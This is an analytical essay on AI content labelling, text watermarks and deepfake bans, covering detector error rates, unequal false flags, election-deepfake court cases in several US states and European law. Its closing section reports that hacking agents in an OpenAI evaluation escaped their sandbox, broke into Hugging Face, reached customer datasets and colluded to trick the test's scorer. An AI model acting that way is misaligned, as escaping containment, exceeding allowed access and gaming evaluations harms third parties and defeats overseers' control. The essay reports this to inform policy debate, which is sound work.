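Both kinds of rule affect people who have harmed nobody. A provider's marking system marks a translated letter the same way it marks a forged confession, and a company that fears a fine under a ban may refuse requests that the ban allows. Critics of each kind of rule say it has a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activities for fear of the consequences. Some of this has already happened, but much of it is only predicted.

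### The backlash against Claude's watermark

After Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text worldwide, Business Insider found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled their subscriptions and spoke to four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Their main worry was how clients, employers and institutions that restrict AI would react to a positive watermark test.

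Anthropic said it had seen no overall rise in cancellations. Earlier, in 2024, Search Engine Journal reported that almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark. The two findings measure different things, because a customer can stop using Claude for job applications without cancelling a subscription.

Much of the anger was about text that a person wrote and Claude only processed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release they had drafted themselves could carry an AI signature if they used Claude to clean it up or translate it. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) contrasted this with the rule that lets a newspaper publish an AI-written article without a visible label once an editor has taken responsibility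 for it. The contrast is slightly unfair, since an article written by Claude would still carry its hidden watermark.

EU law doesn't require marks on such text, although only the final guidelines added translation to the list of exempt editing. The May 2026 draft treated translation as a substantive change that needed a mark, as the law firm Covington noted at the time.

Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves little or no watermark, but this doesn't help with translation, where Claude chooses every word. If a Polish novelist uses Claude to translate her book into English, the plot and characters are hers, but the detector will probably find the watermark throughout.

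Anthropic applies the watermark everywhere because it says it has no "durable way to scope it by region". Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, finds this hard to believe, since websites routinely restrict features by country. OpenAI's decision two months later to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU partly supports him. But a regional watermark misses text generated elsewhere and published in Europe, so Anthropic's approach may serve the law's purpose better. It also marks the text of people whose governments never asked for a watermark.

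Masnick has no sympathy for users who are upset that they can no longer cheat, but he is concerned about people who use AI reasonably. He cites a website that grades AI use on a scale from one to five, whereas a watermark reduces it to "did this use AI at all". A columnist who asks Claude to improve three paragraphs of her own could therefore face the same accusation as one who asks it for the whole column. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports the same fear among Claude users, one of whom protested on Reddit that they had supplied the "instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements".

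The legal scholar Lilian Edwards defends Anthropic in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). She points out that the exemption for standard editing makes a mark optional but doesn't forbid it. She thinks the marking rule would lose most of its value if providers could mark only text that was entirely AI-generated. She sees the problem as what readers infer from a mark, and advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of a text. This advice is prudent, but a novelist who follows it gives up a lawful tool because other people may misunderstand the mark, which is the chilling effect that critics predict.

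Another way to avoid the mark is to remove it. Edwards describes a tool that its developer, Guillaume Meyer, says can do this. She concludes that the AI Act doesn't prohibit it, though Anthropic's terms of use might.

Some critics also said that watermarking must make writing worse because it influences word choice. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson and two of the experts who led the drafting of the EU code rejected this. One of the experts, Kalina Bontcheva, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with the main providers.

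### How often a detector accuses an honest writer

A watermark can lead to a false accusation in two ways. The detector may correctly identify that Claude processed a text, but a reader may wrongly conclude that Claude wrote it. Or a writer's word choices may happen to resemble a watermark in a text that has none. The detector's z-score measures how many more of the watermark's favoured words a text contains than expected, and can be used to calculate how often such chance matches occur.

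Suppose a detector checks a million texts that people wrote without AI. It wrongly flags about 30 if it reports every text with a z above 4, and about 23,000 if it reports every text with a z above 2. A higher threshold protects honest writers but misses more AI text, as the table shows for 200-word passages. The table assumes, as before, that the software favours half the vocabulary at each step and that 65% of the words in a marked passage are favoured.

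| Detector reports a watermark if | Human texts wrongly flagged, per million | Unedited AI passages caught | AI passages caught after someone rewrites half the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| z is above 2 | 23,000 | 99% | 55% |
| z is above 2.33 | 10,000 | 98% | 42% |
| z is above 4 | 30 | 60% | 3% |

A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, the target OpenAI used when it tested its own text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, a much steeper drop than the simple model predicts.

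How much a positive result proves also depends on how common AI text is among the texts that people check. Imagine a university that tests 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- If 1,000 of the essays came from ChatGPT, the detector catches 800 of them and flags 90 honest students, so about one accusation in ten is false.
- If only 100 came from ChatGPT, it catches 80 and flags 99 honest students, so more than half of the accusations are false.
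- If those 100 students each changed a quarter of the words, it catches 17 and still flags 99 honest students, so 85% of the accusations are false.

Repeated testing increases the risk of a false flag. If errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, and about a one-in-800 chance with a threshold of 4.

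OpenAI has limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic lets educational organisations apply for its detector, so a school could end up using it on pupils' essays. In mid-August, The Next Web noted that Anthropic had published no rates of false positives or false negatives. A teacher needs both rates to judge how much weight to give a result.

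Restricting access to detectors prevents casual accusations, but most people then can't test their own work before submitting it or check a result that someone uses against them. The investor Bill Gurley objected that a company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" when only it can read its mark. Anthropic has promised to widen access over time, which would help people defend themselves but also let more people make accusations.

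Masnick named no one who had lost a job or a university place because of Claude's watermark, which was then only weeks old. Mistaken visible labels, however, have already affected people. The Next Web reports that in August X put a "Made with AI" tag on a post in which the White House press secretary announced a resignation, and that the tag later disappeared.

### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

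An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven major test suites for comparing watermarks in text, images, audio and video. Six included no results on performance across languages, cultures or groups of people. The EU and China require providers to mark AI content, but neither requires anyone to check whether detection works equally well for everyone.

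There is direct evidence that text watermarks can lead to unequal treatment. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie in which native and non-native English speakers wrote essays under the same rules about permitted AI help. The AI changed more of the non-native speakers' words, which gave the watermark more places to appear. Their essays therefore carried stronger watermarks, and a detector at the usual thresholds wrongly flagged more of them.

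Anthropic's assurance that proofreading leaves little trace is therefore less reliable for people writing in a second language. Suppose two people follow the rules, and Claude replaces 10% of the words in a native speaker's 200-word essay and 40% in a non-native speaker's. Under the table's assumptions, a detector with a threshold of 2 would flag about 6% of essays like the native speaker's and 38% of essays like the non-native speaker's. A threshold of 4 would flag almost none of the first group and about 1% of the second. The replacement percentages are invented, but the direction of the difference matches Xie's finding.

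Many people are in this position. The think tank CEPA cites a British Council estimate that about four people have learned English as an additional language for every native speaker.

The amount of evidence a detector gets also varies by language. Language models treat many common English words as single tokens but split words in other scripts into several, so the same message in Arabic or Chinese can produce a different score. In audio, the one test suite that looked for differences found that, after certain alterations, women's speech without a watermark triggered more false positives than men's. For images, Nemecek and colleagues know of no published test for such differences.

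A separate threshold for each group could equalise the false-positive rates, but whoever runs the detector would need to know each writer's group. A university would have to record students' first languages to judge their essays, and a student could gain by misreporting hers.

### The price of admitting to AI use

Even an accurate label can harm the person who applies it. LeeYouk reports that in 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. These experiments don't support the idea that a legal duty would remove the stigma because a label would then show only that someone obeyed the law.

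More detailed disclosure may not help either. LeeYouk cites a study of news articles in which detailed explanations of AI use, human oversight and accountability led readers to check sources more often. These explanations also reduced trust and subscriptions, although readers said they preferred the detail. The reason given for using AI matters too. In another study, readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money.

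The evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. In surveys, an "AI-generated" label hardly changed what people said they would like or share, but the two 2026 studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that engagement can fall. A fall is welcome if the post is fake war footage, but the comedian with the singing minister would lose income even though he followed the rules and his joke deceives nobody.

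Platforms cause some of the loss of reach. Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed, according to Axios, and LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting posts that seem to be "AI slop". Edwards fears that automated moderation will start to treat a mark, or even the absence of one, as a sign that content is deceptive. She cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing, which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark, so her fear remains a prediction.

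There is a little direct evidence that fear of labels changes behaviour. LeeYouk interviewed a creator of finance and economics posts who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. She had not disclosed this, partly because she thought the edits were minor, and she worried that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. One interview can't show how common this is. If it is common, the risk of losing viewers by disclosing AI use undermines any labelling rule that depends on creators' declarations.

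### Privacy and small developers

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected to Claude's watermark, arguing that people have a right to "private thoughts free of a digital trail". Anthropic says in response that the watermark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. OpenAI's detector likewise reports only whether it finds a watermark. A text watermark like this is one of the less intrusive ways to disclose AI use.

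Other forms of disclosure intrude more on privacy. Logging requires a provider to keep what its system wrote for each user, including answers about illnesses and debts. China makes companies record who asked for output without a visible label, and India requires a unique identifier in the metadata where feasible. A satirist in either country has reason to worry about who could obtain those records. This chilling effect is inferred from the rules, and nobody has measured it.

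Bans usually invade privacy only after a complaint, when the police ask a provider for account records. The duties that some supporters want to add for intermediaries would affect everyone. If voice-cloning companies had to verify their customers, a woman who had lost her voice to illness would have to hand over identity documents to get a synthetic one. That seems a modest burden if it makes the retired father's caller easier to trace, but she would bear it because of a crime she had no part in.

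For small developers, much of the burden of disclosure is finding out what they must do. A developer who puts a product built on Claude or ChatGPT on the EU market can be a provider with its own marking duty. Anthropic tells such companies to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires. OpenAI leaves its text watermark off for developers unless they turn it on, so a small firm that doesn't know about the option may be sending out unmarked text. Even Google at first gave the maker of a small game the wrong answer about whether Gemini's text was marked.

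The technical cost should fall because Google has released code for its text watermark and OpenAI plans to release its own, so a small provider won't have to invent one. But the Code of Practice also calls for a detector and resistance to attack, and the Commission won't accept a lack of money as proof that a measure is technically infeasible.

The EU's ban on nudification systems affects fewer small developers than mandatory labels do, because it covers only realistic images, video and audio, but complying may be harder for those it does affect. A two-person company with a photo-editing app would need filters, repeated testing and a way to respond to reports of misuse, and it could not use a code library to determine whether those measures were enough.

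### What companies remove or refuse because of bans

Most lawful users will never notice a ban on sexual deepfakes. It burdens people whose work resembles what the law forbids, mostly because companies remove or refuse more than they have to.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's takedown duty is broader than its criminal offence. Someone who publishes an intimate image that is a matter of public concern, such as a photograph of soldiers humiliating a naked prisoner, doesn't commit the offence. The takedown duty has no such exception, so a platform that receives a request from someone identifiable in the picture has 48 hours to decide whether to remove it. The Act doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted the picture and, unlike American copyright law, provides no procedure for restoring a post after a mistaken report.

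The Act gives platforms a clear incentive to remove lawful material, but direct evidence of wrongful removals is harder to find. The FTC's complaint site is for people whose images stayed up, so it will produce little information about lawful posts that were taken down. Sekwenz's count of 130 million removals in the EU's moderation database shows that platforms prefer removal to labelling, but not how many removals were mistakes.

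Companies can respond to legal risk by closing services that people use lawfully. In 2018, within days of the U.S. Congress passing laws against sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section, saying it couldn't take the legal risk without endangering its other services. Many people who had used the section lawfully to look for a date lost it. Those laws threatened websites with much broader liability than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, so this example doesn't show how likely companies are to respond to the Act in the same way.

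Vague standards create a similar incentive for toolmakers. The EU requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against forbidden images, and the guidelines on what this means are still in draft. A hypothetical image tool might receive a million requests a day to edit pictures of people, 1,000 of them for forbidden nudes. A filter that blocks 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others would stop 950 abuses and turn away almost 10,000 lawful requests. The regulation sets no acceptable number for either kind of error, but only the missed abuses can lead to a fine.

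A wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong accusation. Someone whose swimwear advertisement triggers the filter can try another tool, while a student wrongly flagged by a watermark detector may have to defend herself at a disciplinary hearing. But the student may learn about the accusation and be able to answer it. A user whose request is refused often gets no reason, and if a teacher gives up on an illustration, researchers have no record to count.

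Safeguards against banned images are likely to block some sex education material. The EU ban covers intimate images of identifiable people who haven't consented, so it doesn't forbid a realistic picture of an invented patient in a leaflet on breast self-examination. But a filter can't easily tell whether a face belongs to a real person or whether that person agreed, and the simplest safeguard is to refuse all nudity. Artists who work with the nude face the same problem. As part of its response to the Grok scandal, xAI restricted image editing to paying users in January 2026, so people who had used the free version for harmless edits lost access along with the abusers.

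Satire has somewhat more protection. The EU ban leaves out cartoonish pictures, so it allows a caricature of a naked finance minister but not a photorealistic version made without the minister's consent, even if the joke is obvious. The comedian's singing minister is fully clothed, so it falls outside every law on intimate images. A ban on deceptive political content would put it at greater risk, though American courts have had to weigh such bans against free speech.

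Researchers can't always test an abusive tool without committing the abuse themselves. Making an intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence in England and Wales whatever the motive, so a researcher there can't legally test a nudification app on a stranger's photograph. Auditors can use volunteers or invented faces, as Indicator did, but a site that recognises the face as artificial might behave differently. The EU ban allows testing of safeguards against child abuse material. AlgorithmWatch has warned that broad liability would stifle research on open models, but this is still a forecast.

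### The people whom abuse silences

Advocates for victims reply that a count of lost speech must include the speech that abuse suppresses. Shultz and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes of women in politics serve to humiliate them, silence them and push them out of public roles. Their audit linked 46 women and four men in the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. Their earlier audit of national parliaments found a 33-fold gap between women and men, which widened with political seniority.

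They also cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The research found that 22% of the women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work completely.

The 22% had considered leaving but may not have left, just as the ChatGPT users who said watermarks would make them use it less may not have done so. The figure also covers digital violence of every kind, including threats and insults that no deepfake law would stop. Only eight of the 46 women appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

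The exposure is documented, and it falls on people who had no choice about it. A critic of Claude's watermark can write without Claude or use a model that adds no mark. The girl whose classmate digitally undressed her in a holiday photograph never used the tool, and her only precaution is to stop posting pictures of herself. Girls who hear what happened to her may also stop posting, and a record of removed posts would not include the photographs they never shared.

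The reply justifies forbidding the abuse and acting quickly against it, but it doesn't justify every refusal made because of the ban. Blocking the leaflet on breast self-examination doesn't protect anyone in the European Parliament. Legislators could reduce such losses without weakening the protection, for example by giving people whose posts are removed a quick way to contest the removal while the image stays offline. They could also have regulators publish how many lawful and how many abusive requests a safeguard blocks.

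## How US election law tested labels against bans

Election deepfakes allow the fairest comparison of labels and bans. Either might keep voters from believing something false, and American states have tried both. By late 2025, about 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political messages. Minnesota and Texas banned them near an election, while nearly all the others allowed them with a disclaimer. Federal judges have reviewed several of these laws, and the labeling laws have fared no better than the bans.

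### Three kinds of state law

Minnesota's 2023 ban makes it a crime to spread a realistic fake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown, in order to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". The offender must have known, or had reason to know, that it was fake. The law has no exception for parody or for labelled fakes. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks it also forfeits the nomination or office.

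Florida's 2024 law requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to injure a candidate or mislead voters about a ballot issue. The disclaimer must include the words "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". California places a similar duty on candidates and political committees. That duty was still in force when the Los Angeles Times published *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

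Hawaii's Act 191 combined a ban with a labeling rule. From February of each election year until the November vote, it forbade anyone to "recklessly distribute" a realistic fake that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The ban did not apply if the fake "includes a disclaimer informing the viewer that the media has been manipulated". The law covered any communication that supported or opposed a candidate, so it could reach a private person's post.

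A disclaimer requirement and a hybrid law have much the same effect on someone posting a video. Under either one, they must add a label or risk a penalty. The difference matters more in court, where a state defending a hybrid law has to justify the ban as well as the label.

### Which constitutional test applies

The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehood as a general exception to free speech. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they usually require proof that the lie harmed someone.

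When a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, judges apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government must prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end.

Rules that make businesses disclose facts face a much easier test, named after *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in commercial advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

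*Zauderer* concerns commercial speech, and a campaign message is not commercial, even if a label such as "This video was made with AI" appears factual. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court applied a much stricter test to a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charity. The required statement was factual, but the Court objected to the state dictating part of a message that was not simply commercial.

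States defending AI labels also point to campaign finance law. The Supreme Court has upheld rules that require political advertisements to say who paid for them, under a test more demanding than *Zauderer* but less demanding than strict scrutiny. The analogy is partly sound, because both notices give voters a fact they can use to judge the message. But an AI notice on a parody changes the message in a way a sponsor's name does not, because it gives away the joke.

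### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a satirist who posts as Mr Reagan, published a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris said things she had never said. He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning that. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, California's governor found Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw the video. Kohls sued on the day the bill became law.

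The law, AB 2839, applied to people who posted realistic fakes about candidates, election officials or voting equipment, if the fakes were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's chances or to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it. A label protected satire, candidates' fakes of themselves and fakes that broadcasters aired, but it did not protect other speakers.

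In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes could threaten them, citing the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But he found that the law treated speakers and opinions unequally, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and not those that flattered one. He also found that it went well beyond defamation and fraud, because it required no proof of harm.

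California's law failed strict scrutiny because Mendez found that the state had several less restrictive options. It could have limited the law to provable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. It could also have relied on existing law, paid for public education or encouraged fact-checking. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system in which users add corrections to posts. Mendez therefore treated labelling as a less restrictive alternative, but he meant labels that other people attach voluntarily.

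Existing law is a less reliable alternative than this reasoning implies. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant behind the fake Biden calls of voter suppression, although the FCC had fined him.

The compulsory label in AB 2839 failed separately from its ban. When Mendez had provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, he suggested that a labelling requirement on its own might have been constitutional, according to *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog. He also left in place a rule on spoken notices in audio recordings. The problem with the written notice was that it had to be as large as the largest text in the video. If a three-word title filled a quarter of the screen, the eleven-word notice "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" would fill more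 than nine-tenths of it.

That label would probably have failed under *Zauderer* too. Mendez cited a 2019 appeals court decision against San Francisco's health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, which would have covered only 20% of each advertisement. The Pennsylvania bill, which would require a notice covering 30% of each piece of AI content, would face the same objection.

By 2025 Mendez was less open to labels. He applied strict scrutiny to a compulsory disclaimer on parody, writing that it "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size rule, but he refused to keep the rest of the label requirement because it would have covered jokes but not malicious fakes. He also rejected the spoken notice because it applied only to candidates imitating themselves.

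A label rule that covers only a few speakers looks arbitrary, but a general one would compel more people to speak, and Mendez held that any requirement to speak outside commerce faces strict scrutiny. He did not rule on a short, general label, so his decision doesn't prevent one.

California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. Mendez struck it down in August 2025. *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos* (Adams, 2025) quotes the judge as saying that federal law overrode the whole statute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits states' power to hold platforms liable for what users post, and here it invalidated both the labelling duty and the removal duty. Congress can make exceptions to its own law, so the ruling does not threaten the federal takedown duty for intimate images.

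The order on AB 2839 protects only Kohls and his two fellow plaintiffs. California appealed, and according to a brief from the Montana First Amendment Society (2026), the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March 2026.

### Hawaii, Montana and New Mexico

Hawaii's law gave everyone the option of labelling, which avoided one of the faults in California's. Judge Shanlyn Park still struck it down in January 2026, in a case brought by the satire site The Babylon Bee. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a video had to display the notice throughout, in letters as large as the video's largest text, and cite the original material.

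Park objected mainly to the ban underlying the label requirement. Hawaii argued that counter-speech and public education would work less well than its law. But its own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more. Park cited the Supreme Court's rule that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". She also found the law too vague, because it made speakers guess how risky officials would consider a video.

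Her confidence in corrections may be too high. In the experiments on warnings, about half the viewers still held a fake confession against a person after being told it was fake. But this finding does not help Hawaii's argument much, since its disclaimer would have the same limitation.

Montana's 2025 law forbade people to distribute undisclosed deepfakes in the 60 days before voting. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sent mailers showing legislators with AI-generated pride flags and pronoun badges to criticise their votes. Three of those targeted complained to the state's election regulator. The law's sponsor, Janet Ellis, defended it in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, saying it "just requires disclosure".

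Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that the regulator took months to dismiss the complaints. He did so on 20 August, the day before a court hearing, because the law did not apply to satire. That exemption had been there from the start, but Bartel spent the summer under threat of a penalty. On 16 September Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement until the court decides the case. She found that the law probably violates the First Amendment. It covered fakes intended to injure a candidate's reputation, so, like California's law, it singled out criticism.

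The order protects Bartel and his committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Other campaigns in Montana still had to decide whether to rely on the court's reasoning or add the disclaimer.

New Mexico's law is a more direct test of labels because its disclaimer requirement is separate from its ban. Political advertisements made wholly or partly with AI must carry the disclaimer all year. The Washington Times (2026) reports that satire is exempt from the ban, which covers knowingly misleading voters within 90 days of an election, but not from the disclaimer requirement. The Babylon Bee, a satirical site, sued on 11 August 2026. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents the site, gives the maximum fine as $20,000 in *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo*. New Mexico can argue that the disclaimer requirement lets people say anything as long as they add a notice, and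 the Bee can answer that it forces satirists to explain their jokes.

### Why Minnesota's ban still stands

Minnesota's law is the harshest of those challenged, but it remains in force. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, asked a court to block it. In February 2026 the federal appeals court covering Minnesota refused, without deciding whether the ban is constitutional (Colloton 2026, *Kohls v. Ellison*).

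Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because he could not show that the ban threatened him. The ban covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he had labelled his videos as parody. Franson could sue because a reasonable person might believe the unlabelled copy. A governor and a US senator had apparently found the video realistic. But Franson had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction.

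This interpretation gives Minnesota's ban something close to a label exception, although the legislature did not write one. Speakers choose the wording and size of any label, so the state compels no particular statement. This may be the least intrusive way to combine a ban with a label, because an honest satirist can avoid prosecution by adding one word to a title.

But the label protects people only while it stays with the video. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected in its rehearing request that "parody" appeared in the title, not in the video, and that only the video's realism matters under the statute. Someone who reshares the video without its title could therefore commit a crime, even though the video was lawful when Kohls posted it.

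The court denied the rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X. In December 2025 a judge found that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim because it had not shown that it would spread deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X's free-speech claim is undecided. Minnesota had also damaged its own defence when its expert's statement on the dangers of deepfakes cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge threw the statement out.

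| Law | Type | Effect of a label | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Ban with exceptions | Protects satire, broadcasters and candidates' fakes of themselves | Struck down in August 2025 for three plaintiffs; on appeal in March 2026 |
| California, AB 2655 | Platform duty to remove or label | Sufficient for some fakes | Struck down in August 2025 because of federal law |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Hybrid | Protects any fake | Struck down in January 2026 |
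| Montana, 2025 law | Hybrid | Protects any fake | Suspended in September 2026 for one committee and its organiser |
| New Mexico, HB 182 | Disclaimer duty and a separate offence | Required even on satire | Challenged in August 2026 |
| Minnesota, 2023 law | Ban | Can show that a video would not fool a reasonable person | In force, with no ruling on its constitutionality |

### Whether campaigns changed what they did

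The court cases contain a little evidence of deterrence. Bartel's committee feared prosecution over the advertisements it planned for the general election, and the Montana injunction allowed it to run them. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, expected voters to see more AI in campaign advertisements as a result. But the committee had sent its mailers during the primary campaign despite the same law.

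Others refused to comply. In August 2026 The Babylon Bee published a satirical travel advertisement for New Mexico with AI-generated content, and Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) told the court that the site would never use the required disclaimer. People who bring test cases are unusually defiant, so their behavior is weak evidence of what ordinary campaigns do. There is no good evidence that bans kept people from sharing fakes either. Kohls argued that Minnesota's law discouraged people from spreading his Harris video, but users had reposted it more than 240,000 times, and he named nobody the law had deterred.

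Labels may make political deepfakes more respectable without making them less common. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words that Punchbowl News had quoted from him in a written article. The deepfake carried a small AI notice. A campaign that can satisfy the law with such a notice has little reason to stop using deepfakes.

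No study compares campaigns in states with bans, states with disclaimer rules and states with neither. After the California and Hawaii rulings, many campaigns may also have expected courts to strike down their own state's law. If campaigns responded weakly to a law they doubted would survive, we would learn little about how they would respond to one that judges had upheld.

### How much election deepfakes mattered

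Deepfakes appear to have influenced the 2024 elections less than legislators had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found that half were not intended to deceive. For the deceptive half, they judged that the makers could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

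Neither finding measures votes, and a fake could affect a close local race without appearing in worldwide totals. The figures are also two years old. The August 2026 audit of social media found many false depictions of politicians, and tools that imitate a voice or face are now far better and more widely available. Even so, no researcher has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an American election. That weakens the case for the broadest bans, because judges weigh the speech a ban is shown to restrict against a harm that states can mostly only predict.

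### How European courts might decide the same cases

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects political speech strongly, but its Article 10 allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", including to protect other people's reputations and rights. Judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate and weigh speech against those other rights. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a complete ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. It said the central question was not whether the state could have adopted less restrictive rules, which was the question that decided the Californian and Hawaiian cases.

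European judges would therefore probably accept a general duty to label political deepfakes, like the one the EU's AI Act already places on professional deployers, but they might still reject California's screen-filling notice. The AI Act requires only a lighter disclosure for evident satire, which suggests that its drafters anticipated the objection that a label can ruin a joke. Mendez responded to the same objection by striking down California's requirement.

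Minnesota's ban would be harder to defend in Europe, at least as a criminal offence that makes candidates forfeit their office. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer was convicted for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that a presidential candidate was dead. The European Court found that the conviction violated Article 10, partly because he had not forged the paper himself and the penalty was severe. Franson, who reshared someone else's video, could make a similar argument. Under France's milder 2018 law on election falsehoods, a judge can order the removal of manifestly false claims in the three months before a national vote if people are spreading them deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means.

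European law would not always protect satirists better. The German federal government took the Centre for Political Beauty, an artists' group, to court over a deepfake in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced he would seek a ban on the far-right party AfD. In February 2024 a Berlin court ordered the group to stop circulating the video. Under Mendez's reasoning, it would almost certainly have stayed online.

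## What the comparison implies for more capable AI systems

The laws on labels and deepfakes treat an AI system as a source of pictures, voices or text that one person requests and another sees or hears. Companies now also run agents, which act with little human direction and could break into a network, hold thousands of fraudulent conversations at once or help someone build a weapon. The lessons from deepfakes apply to agents only if the assumptions behind labels and bans still hold.

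Disclosure mandates depend on a provider that cooperates by adding the mark and an audience that can act on the information. A voter who learns that a video is fake can disregard it, but a hospital gains little from a notice that the intruder copying its records is an AI.

Bans on harmful uses depend on there being a person with a harmful purpose whom the police can find, and on the harm being small enough to punish afterwards. The case of the student who made a fake nude from a classmate's photograph meets both conditions. He hurt her badly, but a court can still respond to what he did, whereas no court could usefully respond to an engineered epidemic.

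### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and was running them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

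About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had also worked together for days on ways to trick the software that scored the test.

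A disclosure mandate would not have helped. Hugging Face worked out for itself that an AI agent had probably attacked it, but could not tell from that whose agent it was or how to stop it. Hacking was already illegal. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have broken American computer crime law and eventually faced an indictment. But that law generally requires intentional access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to break in, so a prosecutor would struggle to name a defendant.

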